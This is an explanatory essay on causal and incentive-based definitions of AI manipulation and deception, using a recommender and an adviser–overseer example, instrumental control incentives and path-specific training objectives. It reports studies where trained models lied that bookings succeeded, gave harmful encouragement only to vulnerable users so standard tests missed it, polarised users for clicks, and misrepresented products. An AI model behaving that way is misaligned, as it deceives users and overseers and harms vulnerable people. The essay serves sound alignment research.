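# Incentive-based and causal definitions of manipulation by AI systems

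## The question, the causal models used to ask it, and a worked example

Manipulation, in the sense that matters for AI systems, is influence on what a person believes or does that bypasses the person's own judgement. Deception is the special case in which the influence produces a false belief. Both words were first used to describe people, and both normally refer to what the manipulator wants and knows. Over the past several years, some researchers have tried to define them for machines without that reference. They use causal models, which are graphs with equations that record which things depend on which. Such definitions are most needed in oversight, where a person or body (the overseer) decides whether to approve something based partly on what an AI system (the adviser) says.

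*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, make much the same distinction and add that researchers disagree about where the boundary is.

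Influence alone cannot make a system manipulative. An overseer consults an adviser because the adviser knows something the overseer does not, or reasons better, and asking is pointless unless the overseer is willing to change their mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that picks the order of maths exercises for a student. Its purpose is to change what the student believes, and it would be useless if it did not try to. They note that some researchers have nonetheless proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. This definition avoids the need to decide what counts as harm, but it classifies the maths system as manipulative.

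Measuring the influence does not help much either, because it shows only how far beliefs moved. Bengio and colleagues collect experiments that measure it. In one, with 1,242 participants, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked with AI systems, against 9 points after they talked with other humans. In another, with 2,190 participants, three turns of conversation cut belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. Talking people out of a conspiracy theory seems good, but a system that argued people *into* the theory could produce a change of the same size.

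When an AI that reasons better than its overseer changes the overseer's mind, did it convince the overseer or steer them? Here, a change of mind counts as *conviction* if good reasons produced it and the overseer was able to weigh them. It counts as *steering* if it came about because it serves the adviser's objective, whether or not the reasons were good. The same change can be both, since an adviser may give excellent reasons because doing so serves its objective. It is also unclear what "able to weigh" means when the overseer cannot check the argument step by step, which is when oversight of a stronger system most needs the term to be clear. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines how much weight a person should rationally give to the view of an AI that is an authority on the matter. That is the overseer's side of the problem, while definitions of manipulation concern the adviser's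 side.

### Leaving the machine's mind out

Under the traditional definition, as *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes it, a system deceives when it misleads another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of how things are. It is hard to establish that a system has this private picture. A natural test is to change the situation and see whether the model's claims change with it, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes two problems with this. Changing the context can change what the model believes, and language models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An experimenter has trouble telling either of these apart from a deliberate attempt to mislead.

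Many machine-learning researchers avoid the vocabulary of intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) cites work that defines lying by language models without mentioning intent, on the ground that nobody has clearly defined intent for such models. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues instead keep the word and propose a test for intent that an outside observer can run on behaviour.

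The proposed definitions fall into three families, none of which requires a view on machine consciousness. Under a definition by incentive, the set-up gives the system an incentive to change a person's belief if its actions can affect its reward through that change. Under a definition by intention, the system intended the change if some other way of behaving would have served it just as well had the change been guaranteed anyway. A definition by effect concerns what the system's output caused the person to believe or do, compared with some stated alternative.

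They can disagree about the same system. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, because it had too little data or training, or because its training settled on some other decent strategy. In the other direction, a system with random weights could, with tiny probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way by accident. (They treat covertness and harm as further questions, separate from incentive and intent.)

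*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the clearest example of an output that looks deceitful but was not selected for its effect on the user. A program flips two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing in the program selects the concealment for its effect on the user, though anyone judging by that output alone would call the program deceitful. This lack of selection would remain even if the coins were weighted to produce that combination more often.

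A definition by effect can try to exclude the coins by requiring a benefit to the sender. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a signal deceptive when the receiver's response brings the sender an actual or potential gain, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and the receiver's belief does not match the sender's. This definition avoids attributing intention, as it is meant to, but it still requires the sender to have a belief, and the coin-flipper has none. Using it therefore requires an account of what it is for a system to believe something, preferably in terms of behaviour.

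### One small graph

One example is enough to introduce the few tools that all three kinds of definition share. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender system that shows a user either a political or an apolitical post, $D$. The post affects the user's opinion, $O$, and both affect how much the user clicks, $U$. The arrows in the causal graph are therefore $D \to O$, $D \to U$ and $O \to U$. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

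A *structural causal model* consists of the variables to be explained, background factors that the model leaves unexplained, a function for each explained variable that gives its value from its direct causes and its own background factor, and a probability distribution over the background factors, which are independent of one another. All randomness in the model comes from the background factors. In this example, only one of them matters, the user's temper, which is excitable with probability 0.6 and placid with probability 0.4. The function for opinion returns "heated" if the user is excitable and the post is political, and "calm" otherwise. The function for clicks returns 3 for a political post shown to a heated user, 1 for a political post shown to a calm user, and 2 for an apolitical post shown to any user.

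One complete assignment of values to the background factors is a *setting*. This model has two settings, the excitable user and the placid one.

A *causal influence diagram* is the same sort of graph with its nodes marked as chance, decision or utility. Opinion is a chance node, the post is a decision node, and clicks are a utility node. The diagram leaves the decision node's function unspecified. The agent supplies that function, called its *policy*, which gives an action for each thing the agent may observe. Once the policy is fixed, the diagram, with its functions and probabilities, becomes an ordinary structural causal model in which each setting determines everything that happens.

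Arrows into a decision show what the agent can see. There is no arrow from temper to $D$, so the recommender has to treat all users alike. Showing everyone political posts brings an average of $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.2$ clicks, and showing everyone apolitical posts brings 2, so the best policy is to show political posts. If we add an arrow from temper to $D$, the recommender can show political posts to excitable users and apolitical posts to the rest, for an average of 2.6 clicks.

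An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Formally, it replaces the variable's function with a constant and removes the arrows into the variable. A *soft* intervention substitutes a different function instead. Setting the post to apolitical lowers average clicks from 2.2 to 2, but that figure combines two effects, because the apolitical post no longer stirs up the excitable users and also draws clicks directly. Someone worried about manipulation wants to know only the effect that comes through users' opinions.

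The *nested counterfactual* separates them. Everitt and colleagues write it as $U_{O_d}$, the clicks on the post actually shown if the user held the opinion that some other post $d$ would have produced. For example, the apolitical post would leave the excitable user with a calm opinion. To compute the nested counterfactual for this user, we keep the political post but replace the heated opinion with the calm one, which gives 1 click. We then do the same in every setting and average the results.

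| | Excitable user (0.6) | Placid user (0.4) | Average clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political post, as shown | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Apolitical post instead | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Political post, with the opinion the apolitical post would have produced | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Swapping the post reduces the recommender's clicks by 0.2, while swapping only the opinion reduces them by 1.2. The larger figure is the number of clicks the political post gains through its effect on the user's opinion. The formal definition of an incentive to control that opinion builds on this quantity.

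An overseer also makes decisions, so the graph needs more than one agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a *structural causal game*, which is in effect a causal influence diagram with more than one decision-maker and with functions and probabilities attached. It becomes a structural causal model once every agent has a policy. In the paper's running example, a job market, a worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability in the calculations, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system is given the worker's education but not their temperament, so no arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision. University is a greater burden for a lazy worker than for a hard-working one, so a degree can carry information about temperament.

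When an intervention changes a game, its effect can depend on whether the other players know about it, an issue that does not arise with a single agent. Suppose a lottery decides who goes to university. If the hiring system's designers learn of the lottery before they set the hiring rule, they can work out that a degree now reveals nothing about temperament. With the payoffs that Hammond and colleagues use, the best rule is then to hire everybody. If the lottery is secret, the designers keep the old rule, which treats degrees as evidence of temperament. An overseer whose adviser has changed without notice is in the same position as designers who don't know about the lottery.

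*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends this family of models to decisions that recur over time. It also drops the assumption that agents form their beliefs rationally, which real overseers will often fail to do.

This approach depends on someone drawing the causal graph, which is its weak point. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method requires the causal relationships to be known, but reply that these often follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. Carroll and colleagues are less confident, saying that the right nodes are often ambiguous, that the boundaries between a person's preferences, a person's beliefs and the AI system may not be clear, and that the AI may not divide up the world as humans do. Ward and colleagues also distinguish a model of the world as the agent represents it from a model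 of the world as it is, and which model is used can change what the agent is judged to have intended. A toy example avoids these problems by stipulating the graph, which is its main advantage but also a reason not to trust it too far.

### The adviser and the overseer

A plan is safe with probability 0.8. The adviser sees whether it is safe, but the overseer does not. The adviser reports "safe", reports "unsafe" or stays silent. If the adviser reports "unsafe", the overseer takes the plan to be unsafe and rejects it. Otherwise, the overseer takes the plan to be safe and approves it.

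A truth-rewarded adviser earns 1 when the overseer approves a safe plan or rejects an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise. It reports truthfully. An approval-rewarded adviser earns 1 whenever the overseer approves the plan, and 0 otherwise. It always reports "safe". The approval-rewarded adviser is a crude picture of what happens in practice when developers train systems on human ratings. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, give the example of a person who rates a summary highly because it sounds credible, although it leaves out key points.

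In the causal graph, arrows run from the plan's safety $S$ to the report $R$, from $R$ to the overseer's belief $B$, from $B$ to the decision $A$, and from $A$ to the adviser's reward $U$. The truth-rewarded adviser's graph also has an arrow from $S$ to $U$, because its reward depends on whether the decision was correct. No arrow runs directly from $S$ to $B$ or $A$, because the overseer learns about this particular plan only through the report. There are two settings, plan safe and plan unsafe.

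| Plan | Adviser | Report | Overseer's belief | Decision | Adviser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (0.8) | Truth-rewarded | "safe" | safe, true | approve | 1 |
| Safe (0.8) | Approval-rewarded | "safe" | safe, true | approve | 1 |
| Unsafe (0.2) | Truth-rewarded | "unsafe" | unsafe, true | reject | 1 |
| Unsafe (0.2) | Approval-rewarded | "safe" | safe, false | approve | 1 |

Each adviser earns the maximum in both settings, so each policy is optimal, but neither is the only optimal one. Because silence also leads to approval, the approval-rewarded adviser would earn as much by never speaking, and the truth-rewarded adviser would earn as much by speaking up only about unsafe plans. The example stipulates which policies they follow.

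It might look as though the overseer is simply gullible, and that a better overseer would make the problem disappear. But the rule is a sensible one. Suppose the overseer does not know which adviser this is, and gives probability $q$ to its being the truth-rewarded one. Both advisers say "safe" about every safe plan, and only the approval-rewarded one says it about unsafe plans. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is safe, given the report "safe", is

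$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2\,(1-q)}.$$

This probability is 1 when $q = 1$, about 0.89 when $q = 0.5$, and 0.8, the same as before the report, when $q = 0$ and the overseer is certain that the adviser says "safe" regardless. It never falls below 0.8, so approving is the better choice whatever the overseer thinks of the adviser. Only the truth-rewarded adviser reports "unsafe", and only when it is true, so rejecting is then right. Neither adviser stays silent, and silence would leave the overseer with the original 0.8.

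This calculation treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad to keep the arithmetic simple. If approving an unsafe plan were more than four times as bad as rejecting a safe one, an overseer who knew only that the plan had a 0.8 probability of being safe should reject it, and the rule would have to change. For a really dangerous plan, mistaken approval is quite likely that much worse.

The high prior matters too. When 80% of plans are safe, an overseer with an approval-rewarded adviser approves every plan, whether or not it knows how the adviser is rewarded. If only 40% were safe, that knowledge would change its decisions. An overseer who knew would ignore the adviser, reject every plan and be right 60% of the time. One who wrongly thought the adviser was truth-rewarded would approve every plan and be right 40% of the time.

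It also gets approval without changing any of the overseer's decisions. The report "safe" can make the overseer more confident than silence would, but the overseer would have approved either way. Only "unsafe" changes what the overseer does, and only the truth-rewarded adviser sends it. If manipulation were defined as changing the overseer's decisions, only the honest adviser would count as manipulative.

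In the 80% of cases where the plan is safe, the two advisers send the same word and the overseer forms the same true belief. Neither reading the transcript nor checking the report against the facts would distinguish the advisers in these cases. A long record of decisions would, if someone later found out which plans had been safe, because decisions made with the truth-rewarded adviser are always right, while those made with the approval-rewarded adviser are right 80% of the time. Overseers of a system that knows more than they do may never get that record.

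A counterfactual shows how the two advisers differ even in a single case where the plan is safe. Hammond and colleagues give the standard three-step method. The first step updates the background factors on the observations that the plan is safe and the adviser said so. The second intervenes to set the plan to unsafe. The third runs the model forward with the adviser's policy and the overseer's rule unchanged. The truth-rewarded adviser now reports "unsafe", and the overseer's belief changes with the plan. The approval-rewarded adviser still reports "safe", and the overseer still believes it.

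## An incentive to change what a person believes

The recommender's political post gained an average of 1.2 clicks per user through its effect on the user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues build a definition on comparisons of this kind. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,\right] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,\right].$$

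Here $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides, and $d$ is some action it could have taken. The right-hand side is the utility an optimal agent expects, and the left-hand side is the matching nested counterfactual. The condition means that, given what the agent observes and whichever optimal policy it follows, its expected utility would be different if $X$ alone had taken the value it would have had under another action.

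The recommender's only optimal policy is to show everyone political posts. The two sides are then 1.0 and 2.2 clicks, and because they differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

An agent has this incentive only if it can affect the variable and the variable affects its utility. If political posts also reliably made users sleep badly, but sleep had no effect on clicks, the recommender would have no incentive to affect sleep. It also has no incentive to change the opinions users held before they saw any post, because no post can change those, even though they may affect clicks a great deal.

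### The test on the graph

Computing the formula takes functions and probabilities that nobody has for a real system. Everitt and colleagues therefore prove a test that needs only the arrows. A causal influence diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to $X$ and on from $X$ to a utility node. (The causal definition of intention has the same graphical test.)

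One half of this result is *soundness*, which means that there is no incentive where there is no such path. If no path runs from the decision to $X$, then in every setting $X$ has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing it with its value under $d$ changes nothing. If no path runs from $X$ to utility, then changing $X$ does not affect utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

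The other half is *completeness*, which means that for any graph with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities produces the incentive. A particular system with that graph may have other functions and probabilities, and so may lack the incentive. Suppose that 40% of the recommender's users are excitable, instead of 60%. Political posts now average $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$ clicks, so the best policy is to show everyone apolitical posts, for 2 clicks. An apolitical post draws 2 clicks whatever the user's opinion is, so replacing the user's opinion with a heated one doesn't change the number of clicks. The incentive is gone, although the graph has the same arrows as before.

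If the graph is right, a system with no such path has no incentive to change what the person believes, but finding a path shows only that the system might have one. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues accept.

In the full diagram of the recommender, the system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. Only two nodes, the user's clicks and the user's opinions after seeing the posts, lie on a path from the choice of posts to utility. The designers want the system to pursue clicks. The path through opinions is a problem because a more emotional user may click more predictably, which would give the system an incentive to stir users up.

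Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, extend this analysis to recommenders that learn from a long series of interactions and choose each post partly for its effect on later rewards. The path now runs from today's recommendation to the user's later opinions, then to the user's response to a later recommendation, and then to the reward. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender uses this path to manipulate a user's opinions to maximise long-term engagement.

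### Both advisers have the incentive

In the adviser example, a path runs from the report through the overseer's belief and decision to the adviser's reward. Both advisers have this path, so the graph does not rule out an incentive to change the overseer's belief for either of them. The example also specifies functions, so the formula itself is easy to check. The adviser observes whether the plan is safe, so there are two cases for each adviser.

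| Plan | Adviser | Optimal reports | Decision and reward | Decision another report would have caused | Reward with that decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Truth-rewarded | "safe" or silence | approve, 1 | reject (after "unsafe") | 0 |
| Safe | Approval-rewarded | "safe" or silence | approve, 1 | reject (after "unsafe") | 0 |
| Unsafe | Truth-rewarded | "unsafe" | reject, 1 | approve (after "safe") | 0 |
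| Unsafe | Approval-rewarded | "safe" or silence | approve, 1 | reject (after "unsafe") | 0 |

In every row, replacing the overseer's decision with the one another report would have caused reduces the adviser's reward from 1 to 0. Replacing the overseer's belief in the same way has the same effect, because the decision follows from the belief. Both advisers therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's belief and decision, whether or not the plan is safe.

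When the plan is unsafe, the truth-rewarded adviser does best if the overseer believes it is unsafe, and the approval-rewarded adviser does best if the overseer believes it is safe. The formula contains only a "not equal" sign, so it shows that the overseer's belief affects the adviser's reward but not which belief leads to a higher reward.

Whether the adviser has this incentive also does not depend on what it says. An approval-rewarded adviser that never spoke would still have the incentive, because the definition covers all optimal policies at once and so describes the adviser's situation rather than its conduct. Any adviser whose reward depends on the overseer's judgement, and whose reports can change that judgement, has a causal path to its reward through the overseer's belief. This includes every adviser that developers train on human approval, even honest ones, unless the developers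 change the objective to exclude this path.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *MONA*, with a training method they designed for safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the later consequences of its actions, which can teach it long schemes that no human understands. Their method rewards each action only at the time, replacing the later consequences with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will prove. The graphical test confirms that the agent no longer has an incentive to control later states or rewards. But the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The test can therefore distinguish one training method from another, but it can't separate an adviser that gets approval by being right from one that only seems right.

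### From having the incentive to acting on it

An agent may have an incentive and never act on it, and Kasirzadeh and Evans define the two conditions separately. User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender can affect the user's opinions and would gain reward by doing so. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

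They looked for exploitation in a small simulation. A recommender made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. They built in a backlash effect, so that a user who saw posts from the opposing side became more likely to click on posts from their own. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked, and the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on because it had made them more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom its posts could not polarise, it recommended what the user already preferred.

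The centrist is a useful control, because it suggests that the recommender was responding to the causal link and had not just learned to favour divisive posts. But Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a learning algorithm that provably converges on the best policy, so the result mainly shows that polarising users increased reward in this environment, which they had designed to make that possible. The gain was also small. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whatever had done best, got about as much reward.

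The definition of exploitation has the same difficulty as the incentive when applied to the two advisers. Suppose each were trained in a world where reports had no effect on the overseer, who approved every plan. No report would earn more reward than any other, so training would not lead either adviser to favor one. The truth-rewarded adviser warns about unsafe plans only because its warnings change the overseer's mind. Unless it happened to be truthful before training, it too would count as exploiting its influence.

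Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how incentives lead to behaviour in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The four kinds of conversation were therapy-like talks, help with booking a trip, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

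Harmful behaviour appeared or increased in all four within a few rounds of training. The booking conversations most resemble the example of the adviser and the overseer. The user cannot see whether the booking tool has worked, and tends to give a bad rating when told that it failed. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea anyway. When it lies about the booking, it gets its reward by causing a false belief, just as the approval-rewarded adviser does when it reports on an unsafe plan.

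Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that they would rate harmful encouragement highly. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This is to be expected, because treating the two groups differently earns the most reward. It also makes manipulation harder to catch by sampling conversations. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

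The attempted remedies did not work well. Mixing safety data into the training had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the data. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was another way to get a good rating by influencing their beliefs.

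No real users took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that their advice scenario is unrealistic. They argue, from the result at 2%, that a small minority of real users rating this way would be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Such behaviour also increased sharply in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

A follow-up suggests that the link between incentive and behaviour is much weaker. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four environments, made half the users vulnerable and trained 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. All three environments contain a path from the model's message through the user to the reward, but larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation)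 and more in the advice and political conversations (0.81 and 0.72).

The prompts explain part of this. The therapy prompt cast the model as a therapist and described the vulnerable users as easily persuaded, while in the advice conversations the model had to infer vulnerability from how eagerly a user sought validation. Larger models seem to be cautious when told that a user is vulnerable, but better than smaller ones at noticing and exploiting vulnerability they have to infer. Safety training also mattered, since two models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of their own size showed little or no exploitation. The reward permitted harm but didn't require it, because in both the therapy and advice conversations a model could also raise its rating by asking the user questions.

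The evidence from real users is milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly to win "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on these reactions received 28% more of them, and its tone became more bubbly. Optimizing too hard for them produced models that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. This may not have changed anyone's beliefs about the world, but the model did learn from real people's reactions how to influence the person who gives the reward.

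*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to studying an incentive to change beliefs. El and Zou trained two models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media readers, then measured misrepresentation, disinformation and similar faults. These increased in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Some increases were small in absolute terms, such as the rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so at least the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people.

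Frontier models with no special training for the task also respond to incentives unevenly. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six of them in 13,590 scenarios, varying the payoffs, the instructions and how much the model needed to manipulate to succeed. In a bargaining game, the penalty for lying had the largest effect. In a sales task, the payoffs hardly mattered, and the main factor was whether the product was defective. Zaman and colleagues classify the defect as a matter of difficulty, but it is arguably also an incentive, since an honest answer about it loses the sale. The models' ranking for manipulation in one task barely predicted their ranking in another.

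### Objections to the definition

Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive to change beliefs is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. The truth-rewarded adviser illustrates why it is not sufficient. So does their example of a maths tutor, which has such an incentive because its job is to change students' beliefs.

An incentive to change a person's belief is not necessary for manipulation. Imagine an adviser that earns a flat fee whatever the overseer decides. No causal path runs from the overseer's belief to the adviser's reward, so the adviser has no incentive to change that belief, but it might still report "safe" about every plan. Real systems can come to manipulate without an incentive through imitation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model can pick up manipulative habits from novels and internet text, in which case studying the objective alone would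 miss the source of the problem.

They keep the concept despite this because they expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and changing the incentives could stop a system from learning it. That is a good reason to check designs against the definition, but it does little to justify using the definition to judge whether a particular adviser is manipulative. A developer can apply the graphical test to a design before the system exists, without reading transcripts or deciding what the system is thinking.

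The objection about choosing the nodes is harder to answer, because the test can only find incentives on variables that someone has put in the graph. Kasirzadeh and Evans start with a naive diagram that contains only recommendations, the platform's record of the user's behaviour, and rewards. Every path in it runs through behaviour that the designers want the recommender to affect, so the diagram shows no problematic incentive. They then imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The platform's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for what users care about, and adding it reveals the path through users' opinions.

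Lumping variables together can cause the opposite mistake, a false alarm. Suppose an adviser's tone affects only the overseer's mood, and only the overseer's belief about the plan affects the decision. A graph with a single node for "state of mind" would show a path from tone to reward, although neither mood nor belief lies on one. But lumping can't hide a path, because any path through the belief also passes through the larger node that contains it. Someone who wants to show that a system has no incentive to change a belief can therefore use broad nodes and accept some false alarms. This partly answers the worry that beliefs and preferences have no clear boundary.

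Carroll and colleagues add that if an AI system uses unfamiliar concepts, its planning may not look like planning to influence anyone. This matters less for incentives than for intentions, because an incentive depends on what actually affects the reward, and a system can gain reward by changing an overseer's belief without having any concept of belief. It matters more for predicting whether the system will act on the incentive. They see some promise for such predictions in interpretability research, which has found, for instance, activity inside game-playing agents that tracks the flag's status in capture-the-flag.

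In oversight, part of the graph is beyond dispute, because approvals are recorded and the training process turns them into reward by a written rule. But nobody records the belief that comes between the report and the approval, so whoever draws the graph has to decide how to separate the overseer's belief about the plan from their trust in the adviser.

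## Training a system to ignore its influence on beliefs

A developer who wanted to reward a recommender for leaving people with good opinions would first have to specify which opinions are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose avoiding this by removing any incentive for the system to affect opinions. The system would still affect them, but it would gain nothing by doing so. They argue that this makes the system safe if the opinions meet one condition.

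They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle* (hard to specify a reward for) and *manipulable* (easy to harm through deliberate action). A person's political beliefs might be an example. An overseer's belief about a plan is subtle for a different reason. A true belief is clearly better than a false one, but the adviser's reward comes from the overseer's approval, and an overseer whom the adviser has misled will not penalise the adviser for it.

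The condition is that the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. A system can damage an unstable belief even if it has no incentive to do so.

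### Scoring actions as if beliefs had not responded

Ordinary training scores an action by all of its effects on reward. A *path-specific objective* leaves out the effects that pass through chosen variables. To build one for the recommender, the designer first picks a default post, $\bar d$. The next step is to work out what opinion each user would hold after seeing the default post. Each candidate post $d$ then gets the score

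$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{d,\,O_{\bar d}}\,\right],$$

which is the average number of clicks on $d$ if users held the opinions that $\bar d$ would have produced. This is the nested counterfactual again, now serving as the training objective. With the recommender's original numbers (60% of users excitable), the scores are as follows.

| Post | Ordinary score | Score with apolitical default | Score with political default |
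|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Apolitical | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With the apolitical default, the recommender gets no credit for stirring people up with political posts, and it switches to apolitical ones. With the political default, it keeps showing political posts, and excitable users keep getting heated. In both cases it has no incentive to control opinion, because the designer fixes the opinions before scoring any post, so the model used for training has no path from the post to the opinion. The choice of default therefore matters a good deal, but the graphical test can't help the designer make it.

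Farquhar, Carey and Everitt recommend setting the default by simulating how a policy the designer already trusts would affect people. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how beliefs normally change, or hold beliefs fixed at their present value.

In a toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person in and take the short route. If training instead scores the agent's actions as if the person stayed on the path, pushing them gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, perhaps because the agent made a random move, the agent takes the short route.

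Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe the difference as one between trying *not* to influence something and not *trying* to influence it. Penalising a recommender for changing people's preferences gives it an incentive to keep them from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives it no incentive either to change their preferences or to preserve them. This seems better for an adviser, which shouldn't be protecting the overseer's existing opinions. But the system is still only indifferent to its influence. The agent in the toy example would have no incentive to pull the person out of the river, and Ward, Everitt and colleagues concede that path-specific objectives do nothing about echo chambers.

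Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their objective in a recommender simulation built by other researchers, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The recommenders learned to predict clicks over 2,000 steps, and every ten steps a selection procedure replaced the worst of them with copies of the best. This procedure favoured recommenders whose users had developed predictable tastes. The path-specific versions changed how it scored the recommenders. One version scored them as if users still had their original preferences, another as if users' preferences had changed by a simple rule, and a third as if users had been getting random recommendations.

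Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, the third slightly more than the others. They predicted clicks about as accurately as the ordinary recommenders and took less than 15% longer to train. Users' loyalty, which the designers were happy for the recommenders to build, changed as much as it did with the ordinary recommenders.

But preferences still drifted, even under a policy that recommended articles at random. They drifted faster under accurate recommenders, which kept showing people the same topics. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that preferences in this simulation were not stable and that removing the incentive did not make the recommenders safe. They add that one bad example can show that a state is unstable, but that proving a state is stable remains an open problem. People's real opinions could be unstable in a similar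 way, for instance if the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise them.

Their other main difficulty is that, beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure the quantity the objective uses. Suppose today's post affects how often a user comes back tomorrow, which affects both later clicks and later opinions. The objective includes the effect on clicks and leaves out the effect on opinions. To compute it, we would need the same user to come back as often as the candidate post makes them when we count clicks, but as often as the default post would have made them when they form opinions. A simulation can do this because its programmer can run the same user twice and combine the results. With real users, designers have to rely on assumptions or approximations. They also have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when it is a belief.

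### When the only way to earn is to inform

The recommender can still learn when the path through opinion is removed, because clicks also depend directly on the post, but an adviser may have nothing left to learn. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows this difference in two small games.

In the first example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's type, and wants to attack if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If the opponent attacks only those who retreat, the signaller does best by always defending, which deceives the opponent whenever the signaller is weak. This policy averages 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 for the honest policy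 of defending only when strong. Path-specific training holds the opponent's decision fixed, so the signaller's choice affects only the 1 point for matching its type, and it learns the honest policy.

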